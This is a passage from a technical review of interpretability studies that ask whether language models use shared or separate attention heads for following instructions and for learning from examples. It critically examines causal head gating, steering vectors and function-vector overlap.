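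Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, found that linear probes could partly predict, from a model's activations at the end of the prompt, whether its response would follow an instruction. They tested four chat models with roughly 4 to 13 billion parameters, pairing each of five constraints with the same 100 writing tasks. The constraints were to include keywords, avoid them, repeat them a set number of times, leave placeholders, and end with a given sentence. The probes' AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, was between 0.74 and 0.88 on writing tasks not used in training. It was between 0.50 and 0.56 on a constraint not used in training, and training on 25 types of instruction instead of five helped little.

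So the signal is shared across requests but not across constraints, which agrees with Rocchetti and Ferrara. It may amount to less than "knowing". Heo and colleagues appear to have trained one probe on all five constraints together, and the constraints differed in difficulty. Phi-3-mini, the model with the highest AUROC, never failed the keyword-frequency constraint. A probe that only identified the constraint and learned how often the model follows it would do well on new writing tasks but no better than chance on a new constraint, which is the pattern Heo and colleagues found.

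Their steering experiment is some evidence that the signal is more than this. Adding the probe's direction to the last layer made every model follow more instructions, by 2 to 6 percentage points, while adding random directions made them follow fewer. In two Llama 2 models, rewording a prompt moved its representation along the probe's direction more than making the instruction easier did, although this test covered only 20 prompts, all with instructions to avoid certain keywords. The direction may therefore partly reflect how well a particular wording suits the model.

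### Steering vectors for format, length and words

Stolfo and colleagues looked for the instruction itself instead of a sign of success. They took $N$ requests, recorded the residual stream at the last token of each with the instruction ($x_i^+$) and without it ($x_i$), and averaged the difference:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(x_i^{+} - x_i\right)$$

They rescaled $v$ and added it to the stream while the model answered new requests. Across four models with up to 9 billion parameters, format vectors raised compliance from about 10% to about 30% when the prompt contained no format instruction. Compliance with written instructions alone was 60% to 90%, so the vectors reproduce only part of an instruction's effect. The vectors worked poorly for "end your response with this sentence", because the sentence varied from prompt to prompt and averaging probably removed it.

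Each format had its own vector, so these results are not evidence of a single direction for following instructions in general. Length instructions come closer to sharing a direction. Stolfo and colleagues made one vector from requests such as "The answer should be brief", and increasing its strength shortened a movie plot from 324 words to 23. The same vector improved compliance with limits of one to five sentences. But anything that shortens answers will help a model stay under a limit, so this does not show that the model represents "at most three" and "at most five" in the same way.

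Stolfo and colleagues' results for words resemble the example of the imaginary detector. Vectors made from "do not use this word" instructions increased the probability of the forbidden word. They got the model to avoid the word by subtracting a vector for including it. Opposite instructions can therefore use the same direction, which a general probe for compliance could easily miss.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions with one obvious answer and told it not to use that word, for example asking for the capital of France without the word "Paris". The model used the forbidden word in 5% of responses when it had been unlikely to do so anyway, and in 44% when the word was its strong first choice. When the word was the strong first choice, the instruction cut its probability in the final layer from 0.93 to 0.22 where the model obeyed, but only from 0.94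 to 0.86 where it failed. Successes and failures diverged in the last six of the 28 layers. In this case, at least, the constraint works by suppressing an answer the model would otherwise give, which is a different task from working out that the question asks for a capital.

### One counter for many lengths

The clearest case of shared machinery comes from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked it for sentences of a set length, as in "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". When they patched in activity at the token "-word" from a prompt with a shorter target, anywhere from about layer 4 to layer 18, the model became ready to end the sentence early. Three attention heads in layer 18 read from that token, and their combined output grew as the sentence approached its target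 length. The model therefore represents the target length before it starts writing and uses it throughout, so the planning and monitoring accounts can both be right.

The model can also infer a length that the prompt doesn't state. Dunefsky and colleagues gave it two random strings of equal length, 30 to 50 characters, and let it continue a third. When they replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with activations from a prompt with shorter strings, the model predicted that the third would end at about the shorter length. The three heads match against one part of those activations, and that part encoded length in much the same way as after an explicit instruction. This similarity is the main evidence that the heads use the inferred length, and Dunefsky and colleagues do not report ablating the heads.

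This supports the idea of reusable skills and shows how probes could understate sharing. Character count and word count fell into different groups in Rocchetti and Ferrara's Llama model, but in a larger Llama model the same heads seem to handle both words and characters. This result is also the closest these studies of constraints come to comparing instructions with examples, and the two appear to share mechanisms in that case.

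### Instructions that name a task

The most detailed study of task-naming instructions is *Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave OLMo-2 models pairs of instructions for the same input, such as to give the antonym or the comparative of an adjective. The residual stream at the full stop ending the instruction, before the input appeared, already held enough information to help recover the right answer when patched into a prompt with no instruction. Patching two layers at once often helped more than the sum of their separate effects, so testing layers one at a time may underestimate their contribution.

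In the 1-billion-parameter models, Bigoulaeva and colleagues traced which attention heads lay on the main paths from that full stop to the answer. For antonyms, comparatives and the colours of animals, these heads were nearly identical in the first two layers but differed in later ones. They conclude that a common early stage encodes the instruction, which then selects a circuit for the task. But the early heads may be similar because they were all reading from a full stop, and the first layers may process any full stop in the same way.

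One of their prompts combined both kinds of instruction: "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly. Print 'yes' or 'no'." More of the influential paths started at the first full stop, after the task, than at the second, after the constraint. Head activity at the first full stop resembled that for the colour instruction, but activity at the second looked very different. This is only one prompt, but it suggests that the model processes the two kinds of instruction differently.

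Other work finds differences among instructions without establishing separate mechanisms. *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that the most active feed-forward neurons overlapped more within a category, such as mathematics or summarisation, than between categories. Shared vocabulary could explain part of that. *SAIF* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied translation, summarisation and keyword constraints using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into a few features from a large dictionary. Steering worked best with about 15 features together, but these may not be 15 separate concepts, because sparse autoencoders often split one concept into several features.

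If the later heads differ between "give the antonym" and "give the comparative", then finding different heads for an instruction and a set of examples is weak evidence that the two use separate mechanisms, unless both specify the same task. Even then, the result would apply only to instructions that name a task. A model might handle a word limit or a forbidden word through a different mechanism.

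## Can one ability be switched off while the other survives?

When Nam and colleagues turned down attention heads in a small instruction-tuned model until example prompts stopped working, instruction prompts often still worked. Turning down a different combination of heads had the reverse effect. This is the main evidence that the two abilities are separable, in the sense that each can be impaired without the other. The result is less clean than the paper's abstract implies, because the ability they meant to spare held up in both cases for only two of the six tasks.

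### A gate on every head

An ordinary ablation tests heads that the researcher has picked in advance. Causal head gating, the method that Nam and colleagues introduced, tests every head in the model together. Each head gets a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output:

$$Z_{\ell,h} = G_{\ell,h}\,\left(A_{\ell,h}V_{\ell,h}\right)$$

Here $A_{\ell,h}V_{\ell,h}$ is the normal output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $G_{\ell,h}$ is its gate. A gate of 1 leaves the head unchanged, 0 ablates it, and 0.5 halves its output. Together the gates form a mask.

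The model's own weights stay frozen, so only the gates change. The fitting procedure runs the model on prompts with known answers and adjusts the gates, a little at a time, to make those answers more probable. Gates on helpful heads rise and gates on harmful heads fall. A head that makes no difference gets no push in either direction, so its gate may happen to sit near 1 and look important. To expose such heads, Nam and colleagues add a second term, a regulariser, to the loss that the fitting minimises:

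$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\ell,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell,h})$$

The first term is small when the model gives the right answer $y$ to prompt $x$ a high probability. In the second term, $\sigma^{-1}$ (the inverse of the sigmoid function) converts each gate into a number that is positive when the gate is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. If $\lambda$ is positive, raising the gates lowers the loss, so idle gates drift towards 1, and if $\lambda$ is negative they drift towards 0. Nam and colleagues clip the second term to keep it from overriding the evidence from the answers. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) later used the method to reduce overconfident mistakes and clipped the converted gates at −4 and 4, so the second term stops moving a gate once it rises above about 0.98 or falls below about 0.02.

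The fitting has three stages:

1. Fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$, so that only the answers matter.
2. Starting from those gates, fit again with $\lambda > 0$, which favours keeping heads. The result is $G^+$.
3. Starting from the same gates as in stage 2, fit with $\lambda < 0$, which favours removing heads. The result is $G^-$.

Because the last two stages start from the same point, differences between $G^+$ and $G^-$ should come from the regulariser rather than from chance variation between two separate searches.

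### Heads that help, hinder or make no difference

A head is facilitating if its gate stays high even under pressure to remove it, which means the model needs the head for the task. A head is interfering if its gate stays low even under pressure to keep it, which means the model does better without it. If the gate follows the pressure, the head is irrelevant. Each head gets a score for each of the three roles. The gate values below are invented.

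| Head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Facilitation: $G^-$ | Interference: $1-G^+$ | Irrelevance: $G^+(1-G^-)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

Head 1 facilitates, head 2 interferes and head 3 is irrelevant. (One sentence of the paper swaps $G^+$ and $G^-$ in the irrelevance formula. The version used here, from the paper's own table, matches the definition.)

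Nam and colleagues checked these scores on four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using problems in mathematics, syntax and common sense. They started from $G^+$, switched heads fully on and fully off in order of their scores, and measured how the probability of the right answer changed. Switching off facilitating heads lowered that probability, switching off interfering heads raised it, and switching off irrelevant heads left it almost unchanged.

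Nam and colleagues also compared the facilitation scores from gating with the results of activation patching, using the six word tasks from the original function-vector study and a set of abstract pattern tasks such as "flow, Started, flow". The heads that patching identified had much higher facilitation scores than the rest, but a head with a high score may not be one that patching identifies. Nam and colleagues describe gating as more sensitive but less precise than patching. Gating misses few of the heads that matter, but a high score is weaker evidence that a particular head matters.

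A later result suggests some caution about calling a head irrelevant. The paper would call a head irrelevant if its gate is high in the keeping fit and low in the removing fit, but the page for the accompanying code, PyPI's *Causal Head Gating (CHG)*, classifies such a head as interfering. Ren and colleagues use the code's definition. When they removed these heads from Llama-3.1-8B, its accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU fell from about 60% to 43%. Accuracy should have risen if the heads were interfering, or stayed the same if they were irrelevant. Ren and colleagues typically fitted their gates on fewer than 50 questions, so the heads were probably unnecessary for those questions but necessary for others.

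### The same head in different fits

Nam and colleagues fitted the gates ten times for each model and dataset, changing only the random seed. Few heads kept the same role in all ten fits. The figures below show the share of heads that scored at least 0.5 for facilitation or interference in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model they also used to compare instructions with examples.

| Task | Facilitating in all ten fits | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in all ten fits | Interfering in at least one |
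|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 56.1% |
| Common sense | 3.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% | 55.7% |
| Mathematics | 18.3% | 74.4% | 0.1% | 47.2% |

Redundancy can explain some of this. If either of two heads can supply the task signal, a fit that favors removing heads will keep one and drop the other, and which one it keeps may depend on the seed. The kept head then looks facilitating and the dropped head looks irrelevant, but another fit may reverse these labels.

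Heads often helped in one fit and did harm in another, which redundancy does not explain. In the syntax row, 72.8% and 56.1% add up to 128.9%, so at least 28.9% of heads must have done both. A head could do both if it counteracts another head. Gao and Gao's "brake" heads, which suppress the most recent label, are useful while other heads are promoting that label, and could be harmful once those heads are gone.

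Nam and colleagues conclude that modularity is low. They argue that a head has no fixed role, and that a model contains many overlapping circuits, each sufficient for the task, in which a head's effect depends on which other heads are active. The data support this, though the contrast between "all ten" and "at least one" exaggerates the instability, because the first figure excludes a head that facilitated in nine fits out of ten and the second includes a head that did so only once.

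Some heads were also much more likely to be chosen than others. In an average syntax fit, 25.6% of heads were facilitating. If each fit had drawn that many at random, about 95% of heads would have been facilitating at least once in ten fits. Nam and colleagues found 68% to 73% across the four models.

Roles were more consistent in mathematics, where 18% to 38% of heads, depending on the model, were facilitating in every fit. An average of 52.6% of heads were facilitating in any one fit, about twice the share for syntax or common sense. Nam and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the problems, which require several steps of reasoning. One-word tasks such as naming a capital are probably closer to the syntax and common-sense problems, so a mask that breaks such a task is probably one of several that would.

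### One mask with two opposite aims

Causal head gating by itself cannot separate inferring a task from executing it, because a model needs the heads for both steps to answer correctly. Nam and colleagues therefore devised a contrastive version, which compares two kinds of prompt for the same task. They could have fitted a mask to each kind and compared the two. Instead they fitted a single mask that keeps one kind of prompt working and breaks the other:

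$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}(G) = \mathcal{L}(G; \mathcal{D}_R, \lambda) - \mathcal{L}(G; \mathcal{D}_F, \lambda)$$

$\mathcal{D}_R$ is the set of prompts to retain, and $\mathcal{D}_F$ is the set to forget. The minus sign makes the fitting lower the probability of the right answers on $\mathcal{D}_F$ instead of raising it. The resulting mask is meant to turn down heads that the prompts in $\mathcal{D}_F$ need but those in $\mathcal{D}_R$ don't.

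The formula has a problem as printed. The regulariser depends only on the gates and on $\lambda$, which are the same in both terms, so it cancels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}(G) = -\sum_{\mathcal{D}_R} \log P(y \mid x; G) + \sum_{\mathcal{D}_F} \log P(y \mid x; G)$$

Nam and colleagues specify that $\lambda$ is negative, which would make no sense if the term had no effect, so they may have used a slightly different loss in practice. The code page lists no contrastive module, so it doesn't show which loss they used. If they did use the printed loss, nothing pushed idle gates towards 0 or favoured gates near 0 or 1 over those in between. A mask could then break one kind of prompt by slightly weakening many heads, including heads that both kinds of prompt use, and it would be a mistake to read the mask as a list of heads that belong to one ability.

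The loss can also keep falling indefinitely as the forgotten answers become less probable, whereas the retained prompts can lower it little further once their answers are nearly certain. Suppose that a forgotten answer has a probability of only 1%, so the model already gets the question wrong. Cutting that probability to 0.01% still lowers the loss by $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. Letting a retained answer fall from 90% to 1% raises the loss by $\ln 90$, or about 4.5, so the two changes together lower the loss. Fitting can therefore remove an ability that was meant to be retained, even if the model could have kept it.

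### Six word tasks

Nam and colleagues applied the contrastive method to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the six word tasks: giving an antonym, capitalising a word, naming a country's capital, translating from English to French, putting a verb in the past tense, and making a noun plural. Example prompts contained ten question-and-answer pairs followed by a query. Instruction prompts described the task, as in "Given an input word, generate the word with opposite meaning". The researchers fitted each mask on five tasks and tested it on the sixth, holding out each task in turn. They did this once to forget examples and once to forget instructions.

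On the held-out task, the forgotten kind of prompt stopped working. Accuracy on example prompts fell to zero when the mask was fitted to forget examples, and accuracy on instruction prompts collapsed when it was fitted to forget instructions. The retained kind of prompt did less consistently well. These are the results when making nouns plural was the held-out task:

| Mask | Accuracy with examples | Accuracy with an instruction |
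|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% |
| Fitted to forget instructions | 92% | 0% |
| Fitted to forget examples | 0% | 21% |

The second row shows a clean dissociation, because the model could no longer make a noun plural when told to but could still do so in almost every case when shown examples. The dissociation in the third row is much weaker. Nam and colleagues call the fall from 98% to 21% the more modest of the two drops. It is smaller than the other drop, which went to zero, but the model still lost nearly four-fifths of its correct answers on the prompts it was supposed to keep handling.

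They list the tasks on which the retained kind of prompt stayed robust, without stating a cut-off:

| Held-out task | Instructions survive forgetting examples | Examples survive forgetting instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | no | no |
| Capitalising | no | yes |
| Country to capital | yes | no |
| English to French | yes | yes |
| Present to past tense | yes | yes |
| Singular to plural | no | yes |

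When the other ability was switched off, instruction following survived in three of the six tasks and in-context learning in four. Only the translation and past-tense tasks showed survival in both directions, as a strong double dissociation requires. Neither ability survived in the antonym task, which Nam and colleagues use to introduce the contrastive method.

For the two tasks that pass, the two kinds of prompt probably don't just rely on a shared mechanism to different degrees. With the mask for forgetting examples applied, the model could still translate a word when instructed to, so the heads that retrieve French words must still have been working. Unless the model retrieves the same word in different ways for the two prompts, the mask must have interfered with an earlier step, such as inferring the task or passing it on to later layers.

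The failures are harder to interpret. If some heads help both to represent a task and to execute it, as Nam and colleagues suspect, damage to one step would spread to the other. This is plausible, but the forgetting term in the loss has no limit, which could produce the same pattern even if the two steps shared no heads. Capping that term, so that the fitting gains nothing more once an answer is clearly wrong, would help distinguish these explanations. If performance on plural instructions then stayed near 98%, the uncapped loss would explain the fall to 21% better than shared heads would.

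In the body of their paper, Nam and colleagues conclude that the circuits "may be separable at the head level", depending on the task, which matches these mixed results. In the abstract, they say more firmly that instruction following and in-context learning "rely on separable mechanisms". In their list of contributions, they go further and say that one can be suppressed "without disrupting the other". That is not true of plurals, where the model lost most of its accuracy on instructions when it forgot examples. Yang and colleagues cite the firm claim that the mechanisms are separable, although they argue for shared machinery.

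### Two abilities or two formats?

These results come from one instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters, tested on tasks with very short answers. Even for that model, inferring separate mechanisms from the split requires care, because the fitting procedure searched for the split. Losing one ability while keeping the other is more surprising when a researcher ablates heads chosen for some other reason than when an optimiser has adjusted every gate in the model to drive the two scores apart.

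Nam and colleagues partly guard against this problem by testing the masks on a held-out task. A mask that only disrupted the particular words in its five fitting tasks would not be expected to affect a sixth. The masks did affect it, so they must have acted on something that example prompts share across tasks, or that instruction prompts share. Each mask also has only one number per head, which leaves little room to encode specific word pairs.

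But the example prompts share more than the need to infer a task. Each contains ten pairs in the same question-and-answer layout, and all are presumably much longer than the instruction prompts. The sixth task has this layout too, so a mask that stopped the model from coping with long, repetitive prompts would pass the held-out test as well as one that stopped it from inferring tasks. The mask would then have separated two prompt formats, and the two abilities might still share a mechanism.

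Nam and colleagues do not report a control that fits a contrastive mask to two prompts that differ in format but use the same ability. The prompts could be two wordings of an instruction, or the same ten examples laid out with "Q:" and "A:" in one prompt and with arrows in the other. If the method could break performance on one format and spare the other, a split between instructions and examples would be weak evidence of separate mechanisms, but if it could not, the original result would be much stronger.

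The size of the collapse also suggests that the masks did more than stop the model from learning a mapping. GPT-J, a different model, still got some answers right on the same six tasks when its examples were shuffled. A model that had lost only the pairing between words should also get some right from the general form of the examples. Zero accuracy means that the masked model could not use even that form, or that the mask was steering it towards wrong answers, which the loss rewards.

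It is also unclear what the instruction prompts contained. Nam and colleagues write that they replaced the ten pairs with "the task instruction and a single example". That example could be just the word to be transformed, in which case the comparison is between instructions alone and examples alone, or it could be a worked pair, such as "Japan: Tokyo". The code page describes tools for building few-shot prompts but lists no instruction prompts.

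If the example was a worked pair, the experiment compared prompts containing ten examples with prompts containing an instruction and one example. The mask for forgetting instructions would then have disrupted performance on prompts that included an example, while leaving performance on ten-example prompts intact. It would be odd to describe that as the loss of instruction following alone. In the opposite test, where instruction following survived, some of the accuracy on instruction prompts might have come from the one example.

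Even if all these doubts were resolved in favour of Nam and colleagues, the two abilities could still share most of their heads. Suppose that translating a word takes 60 heads with examples and 60 with an instruction, and that 50 of them are the same. Turning off the ten heads used only with examples would break example prompts and leave instructions untouched, and turning off the ten used only with an instruction would do the reverse. This would be a perfect double dissociation, even though five-sixths of the heads used for each ability were also used for the other. Nam and colleagues report accuracies for this experiment but not which heads the masks turned down, so the results cannot show how much the two sets of heads overlap.

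## Do instructions and examples rely on the same attention heads?

Davidson and colleagues measured the overlap between the two sets of heads, which the gating experiment did not. They ranked the attention heads in several models by how much each one helps with example prompts and, separately, with instruction prompts, then compared the top 20 from each ranking. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where Nam and colleagues had switched off each ability, seven heads were in both top 20s. That is fewer than we would expect from a single shared mechanism, but about twelve times as many as we would expect by chance.

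### Function vectors from instructions

The procedure for finding function-vector heads compares prompts containing correct examples with prompts whose answers have been shuffled. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues replaced it with three kinds of text unrelated to the task, shown here for the instruction "Country to capital city correlation".

| Kind of replacement | Example |
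|---|---|
| Tokens sampled from the model, each about as probable as its counterpart in the instruction | "ields Plug AD Allman" |
| A fragment of real text | "A major German defensive position" |
| An instruction for a different task | "English to German dictionary lookup" |

Each replacement roughly matched the instruction in length and in the probability the model assigned to it. Without this matching, a head's score could partly reflect how strange the replacement was.

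The remaining steps are the same as for examples, except that the replacement text takes the place of the shuffled prompt. The researchers averaged each head's output over 100 instruction prompts that the model had answered correctly, and built the instruction function vector from the 20 heads with the highest causal scores. A head's causal score is the average rise in the probability of the right answer when its output is restored.

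A larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, wrote the instructions after seeing examples of each task, and Davidson and colleagues kept the five that worked best for each model. The 50 tasks, most of them from the original function-vector study, included giving antonyms, naming capitals, translating words, and picking the fruit out of a list. The researchers left out six classification datasets because the instructions often didn't specify the form of the answer. They tested 12 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, focusing on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B.

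Adding an instruction function vector to a bare query, a third of the way through the layers, raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The researchers had expected less, because instructions can describe one task in many ways, which might leave a representation too spread out for a few heads to capture. With the instructions written out, the two tuned Llama 3 models reached 83% and 85%, so the vectors reproduce a large part of an instruction's effect but not all of it.

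The vectors worked less well outside the setting they came from. Instruction vectors did poorly when added to prompts with shuffled examples, and example vectors lost some of their effect on bare queries, though the drop was smaller. This suggests that instructions and examples produce different vectors, because the source would not matter if the vectors were the same.

### Seven heads out of 20

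Two lists of 20 heads will sometimes share a head by accident. If a model has $N$ heads and both lists are random, each head on one list has a $20/N$ chance of being on the other, so the expected overlap is

$$\frac{20 \times 20}{N}$$

| Model | Layers × heads per layer | Shared heads in the top 20 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 × 24 = 672 | 7 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 × 32 = 1,024 | 4 | 0.4 |

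The counts were the same in the base and tuned versions of each model. Random lists would share seven or more heads about once in 2.5 million draws in the smaller model, and four or more about once in 2,400 draws in the larger one.

These odds somewhat overstate the evidence, because heads that help with any task tend to be in certain layers. If only a quarter of the heads could plausibly make either list, the expected overlap would be 2.4 in the smaller model and 1.6 in the larger one. Seven shared heads would still be many more than expected, but four would be much less surprising.

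There is good evidence that instructions and examples rely on some of the same attention heads, at least in the smaller model, but most of the top heads differ. These counts fit Davidson and colleagues' description of the mechanisms as different but partly overlapping. The shared heads can still produce different outputs for the two kinds of prompt. Davidson and colleagues found that these outputs were more alike in later layers than in earlier ones, and less alike than the outputs for short and long instructions.

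The overlap between the lists may understate how many heads are shared. A cut-off at 20 counts a head that ranks 15th for examples and 25th for instructions as mattering only for examples. Averaging over tasks can also hide shared heads. Wang found components that support the answer in one task and oppose it in another, and a head like that could average close to zero and miss both lists. Scoring heads one at a time may also miss shared heads if heads work in combination, as Bigoulaeva and colleagues found layers do when a model processes an instruction.

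The two rankings also use different baselines. Shuffled examples still show that the answer should be a capital, so a head scores well on examples if it supplies the link between each country and its own capital. A fragment of real text gives no information about the answer, so a head can also score well on instructions just by conveying that the answer should be a city. These baselines could therefore produce two different lists even if the model handled both prompts in the same way. The top heads for instructions changed little across the three kinds of replacement text, which is reassuring, but all three remove information about the type of answer that shuffled examples keep.

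It would help to know how much the lists of top heads change when the kind of prompt stays the same but the wording or task changes. Short and long instructions produced very similar lists, so wording probably doesn't explain the difference between instructions and examples. Changing the task may matter more. *Weight Patching* (2026) compares six tasks from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions such as length limits, and reports limited overlap among their top-ranked heads. Task differences cannot explain the result here, since Davidson and colleagues averaged over the same tasks for both kinds of prompt, but the limited overlap is another sign that lists of top heads change easily.

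### A few strong heads or many weak ones

The top heads for examples had larger effects than the top heads for instructions. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, restoring one of the top 20 heads for examples raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.6 percentage points, while restoring one of the top 20 heads for instructions raised it by 0.7 points. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the averages were 1.5 and 0.7 points.

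A few very strong heads account for most of this gap. In the smaller tuned model, the mean score of the top 20 heads was 3.6 times as high for examples as for instructions, but the median was only about 1.4 times as high. When Davidson and colleagues extended the comparison to the top 100 heads, the ratio of the means fell to 2.5 and the medians were almost equal. They conclude that the model uses a small set of heads to infer a task from examples and more heads to infer it from an instruction.

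This is plausible, though the baselines may again explain part of it. One head may be enough to make a model output "Cairo" when the prompt already requires a capital. If the prompt is a fragment about a German defensive position, the model may need several heads to make "Cairo" even somewhat likely, and each will have a low score by itself.

If instructions do rely on more heads than examples do, a list of 20 heads captures less of the mechanism for instructions than for examples. Examples could also use some of the heads missing from the instruction list.

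### Swapping the heads

Davidson and colleagues also tested what each list of heads can do under the other kind of prompt. They borrowed the idea from brain imaging, where researchers use one task to locate a region and then record from it during another. They took the heads they had found with instructions, averaged those heads' outputs over example prompts, and added the resulting vector to the model. They also did the reverse, averaging the example heads' outputs over instruction prompts.

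Both mixed vectors did worse than the ordinary ones. Accuracy fell less when the vector used instruction heads' outputs on example prompts than when it used example heads' outputs on instruction prompts, except in the test with shuffled examples in the base models. As a control, the researchers built vectors from the heads with the lowest absolute scores and from those with the most negative scores. These left accuracy at or below the baseline, so an arbitrary set of heads would not have worked.

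The causal scores were similarly asymmetric. The figures below are the average gain per head in the probability of the right answer, in percentage points.

| Heads found with | Tested on | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Examples | 2.56 | 1.47 |
| Instructions | Examples | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Instructions | Instructions | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Examples | Instructions | 0.27 | 0.19 |

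Instruction heads gain 0.41 points on examples in the smaller model, and example heads gain only 0.27 on instructions. Davidson and colleagues infer that instruction following uses heads that play a minor role in learning from examples, while the heads that matter most for examples are less useful for instructions. They think this supports the view that learning from examples is the more basic ability.

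The asymmetry reverses if we divide each effect by that of the best heads for that kind of prompt. In the smaller model, on example prompts, instruction heads have 16% of the effect that example heads have (0.41 out of 2.56), while on instruction prompts, example heads have 37% of the effect that instruction heads have (0.27 out of 0.72). In the larger model, the shares are 25% and 28%. The base versions of both models show the same reversal. Davidson and colleagues considered whether scores are simply higher for examples, and rejected this because the median head in the whole model scores higher for instructions. But the median head has almost no effect in either case, so it is a poor guide to the scale of the top scores.

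The accuracy results are also hard to interpret because the two mixed vectors differ in both the heads and the prompts. If outputs recorded on example prompts carry a stronger task signal regardless of head, the vector that uses them will produce higher accuracy, and this would not be evidence of anything special about instruction heads.

The better-supported finding from the swap is that each list of heads has some use under the other kind of prompt. Each list's average effect there was hundreds of times that of the median head, though much of it may come from heads that appear on both lists.

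### Adding both vectors

If the two function vectors carried the same information, adding both should be no better than adding more of one. Davidson and colleagues added both to the residual stream after the same layer, and in three of their four main models this gave higher accuracy than either vector alone. The exception was the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, apparently because intervening a third of the way through the layers works poorly in that model.

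Davidson and colleagues then added the same vector twice. In some models and tests, this worked about as well as adding one of each, and occasionally better. Part of the benefit of using both vectors therefore comes from a stronger push in a direction that already helped, as they acknowledge. The advantage of using both was clearer when they tested a vector outside its own setting and when they chose the best layer for each model, so the stronger push may not explain the whole benefit. A stricter test would find the best strength for each vector alone before comparing it with the best combination.

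Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, averaged an instruction vector with a vector from five examples instead of adding them. They used Idefics2, a model that takes both images and text, and took the vectors from the residual stream without selecting any heads. The average improved accuracy on image queries by 18% over the example vector alone. Extra strength is an unlikely explanation for this gain, because an average is never longer than the longer of the two vectors.

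Even this does not establish that the vectors carry different information, because averaging could help just by reducing noise. A vector from five examples depends partly on which five the researcher picked, and averaging two noisy versions of the same vector removes some of that noise. Averaging would therefore help even if instructions and examples conveyed the same thing. Luo and colleagues did find that results varied less after averaging. They suggest that the instruction defines the task in general terms and the examples clarify the format of the answer. That would be a difference in content, but they did not separate its effect from that of noise reduction.

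The claim that instructions and examples provide complementary information is therefore plausible but unproven. Combining them may well be good practice for other reasons, and its success is weak evidence of which heads the model uses.

### Other ways to choose the heads

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their method's failure to find a common task representation does not prove that none exists. They studied simple tasks in small models, used one definition of a task representation and one prompt template for each kind of prompt, and ran each condition once. Yang and colleagues identify heads whose outputs name the task in words. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these are largely different from the top 20 function-vector heads, so a search for function vectors would miss most of them.

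The method used to select heads matters even for instructions alone. *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors* (Pham, Segeler and colleagues, 2026) compared the causal score described above with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), using the instructions and most of the tasks from the earlier study. LRP works backwards through the network from the model's answer, dividing the credit for that answer among the components that produced it.

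To use LRP, the researchers first marked the words that define the task, such as "country" in "Predict the country of the capital city". They removed words from each instruction by hand until removing any more would have left the task undefined. A head's score is the credit it earns by attending to those words from the final position $S$:

$$\rho^h = \sum_{j \in J} \max\left(R(A^h_{S,j} \mid y),\, 0\right)$$

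Here $J$ is the set of marked tokens, $A^h_{S,j}$ is how strongly head $h$ attends to token $j$, and $R(\cdot \mid y)$ is the credit that this attention receives for the answer $y$.

The two methods picked mostly different heads for the same instructions. The few heads both selected were in the middle layers. Vectors built from the LRP heads gave higher accuracy, by up to 19 percentage points, in all three models tested, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters. Capitalisation and translation worked to a meaningful degree only with the LRP heads.

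LRP's advantage appeared when one set of heads was used for every task. When Pham and colleagues chose a separate set for each task, the causal scores did about as well as LRP. They point out that Davidson and colleagues had found mostly distinct heads for examples and instructions, but that even with instructions alone, mostly distinct sets of heads can give similar accuracy.

If two largely separate sets of heads can each convey the same instruction, then finding different heads for examples and instructions is weaker evidence that they use different mechanisms. The model has more than one source of the same information, and a ranking may pick out only the strongest. Examples and instructions could therefore have different top heads while sharing many lower-ranked ones. But this does not explain away the original result, because Davidson and colleagues used the same kind of causal score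 for both kinds of prompt. Pham and colleagues studied only instructions, so the obvious next experiment is to apply LRP to example prompts as well and count the shared heads again.

They also put each head's average output back at the head it came from, instead of summing the outputs into one vector and inserting it at a single layer. This improved accuracy by up to 16 percentage points. The summed vector, which Davidson and colleagues used for their accuracy tests, therefore loses some of the information in the heads' outputs, and comparisons between summed vectors may miss similarities or differences that depend on where each head acts.

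### Does any change of format have the same effect?

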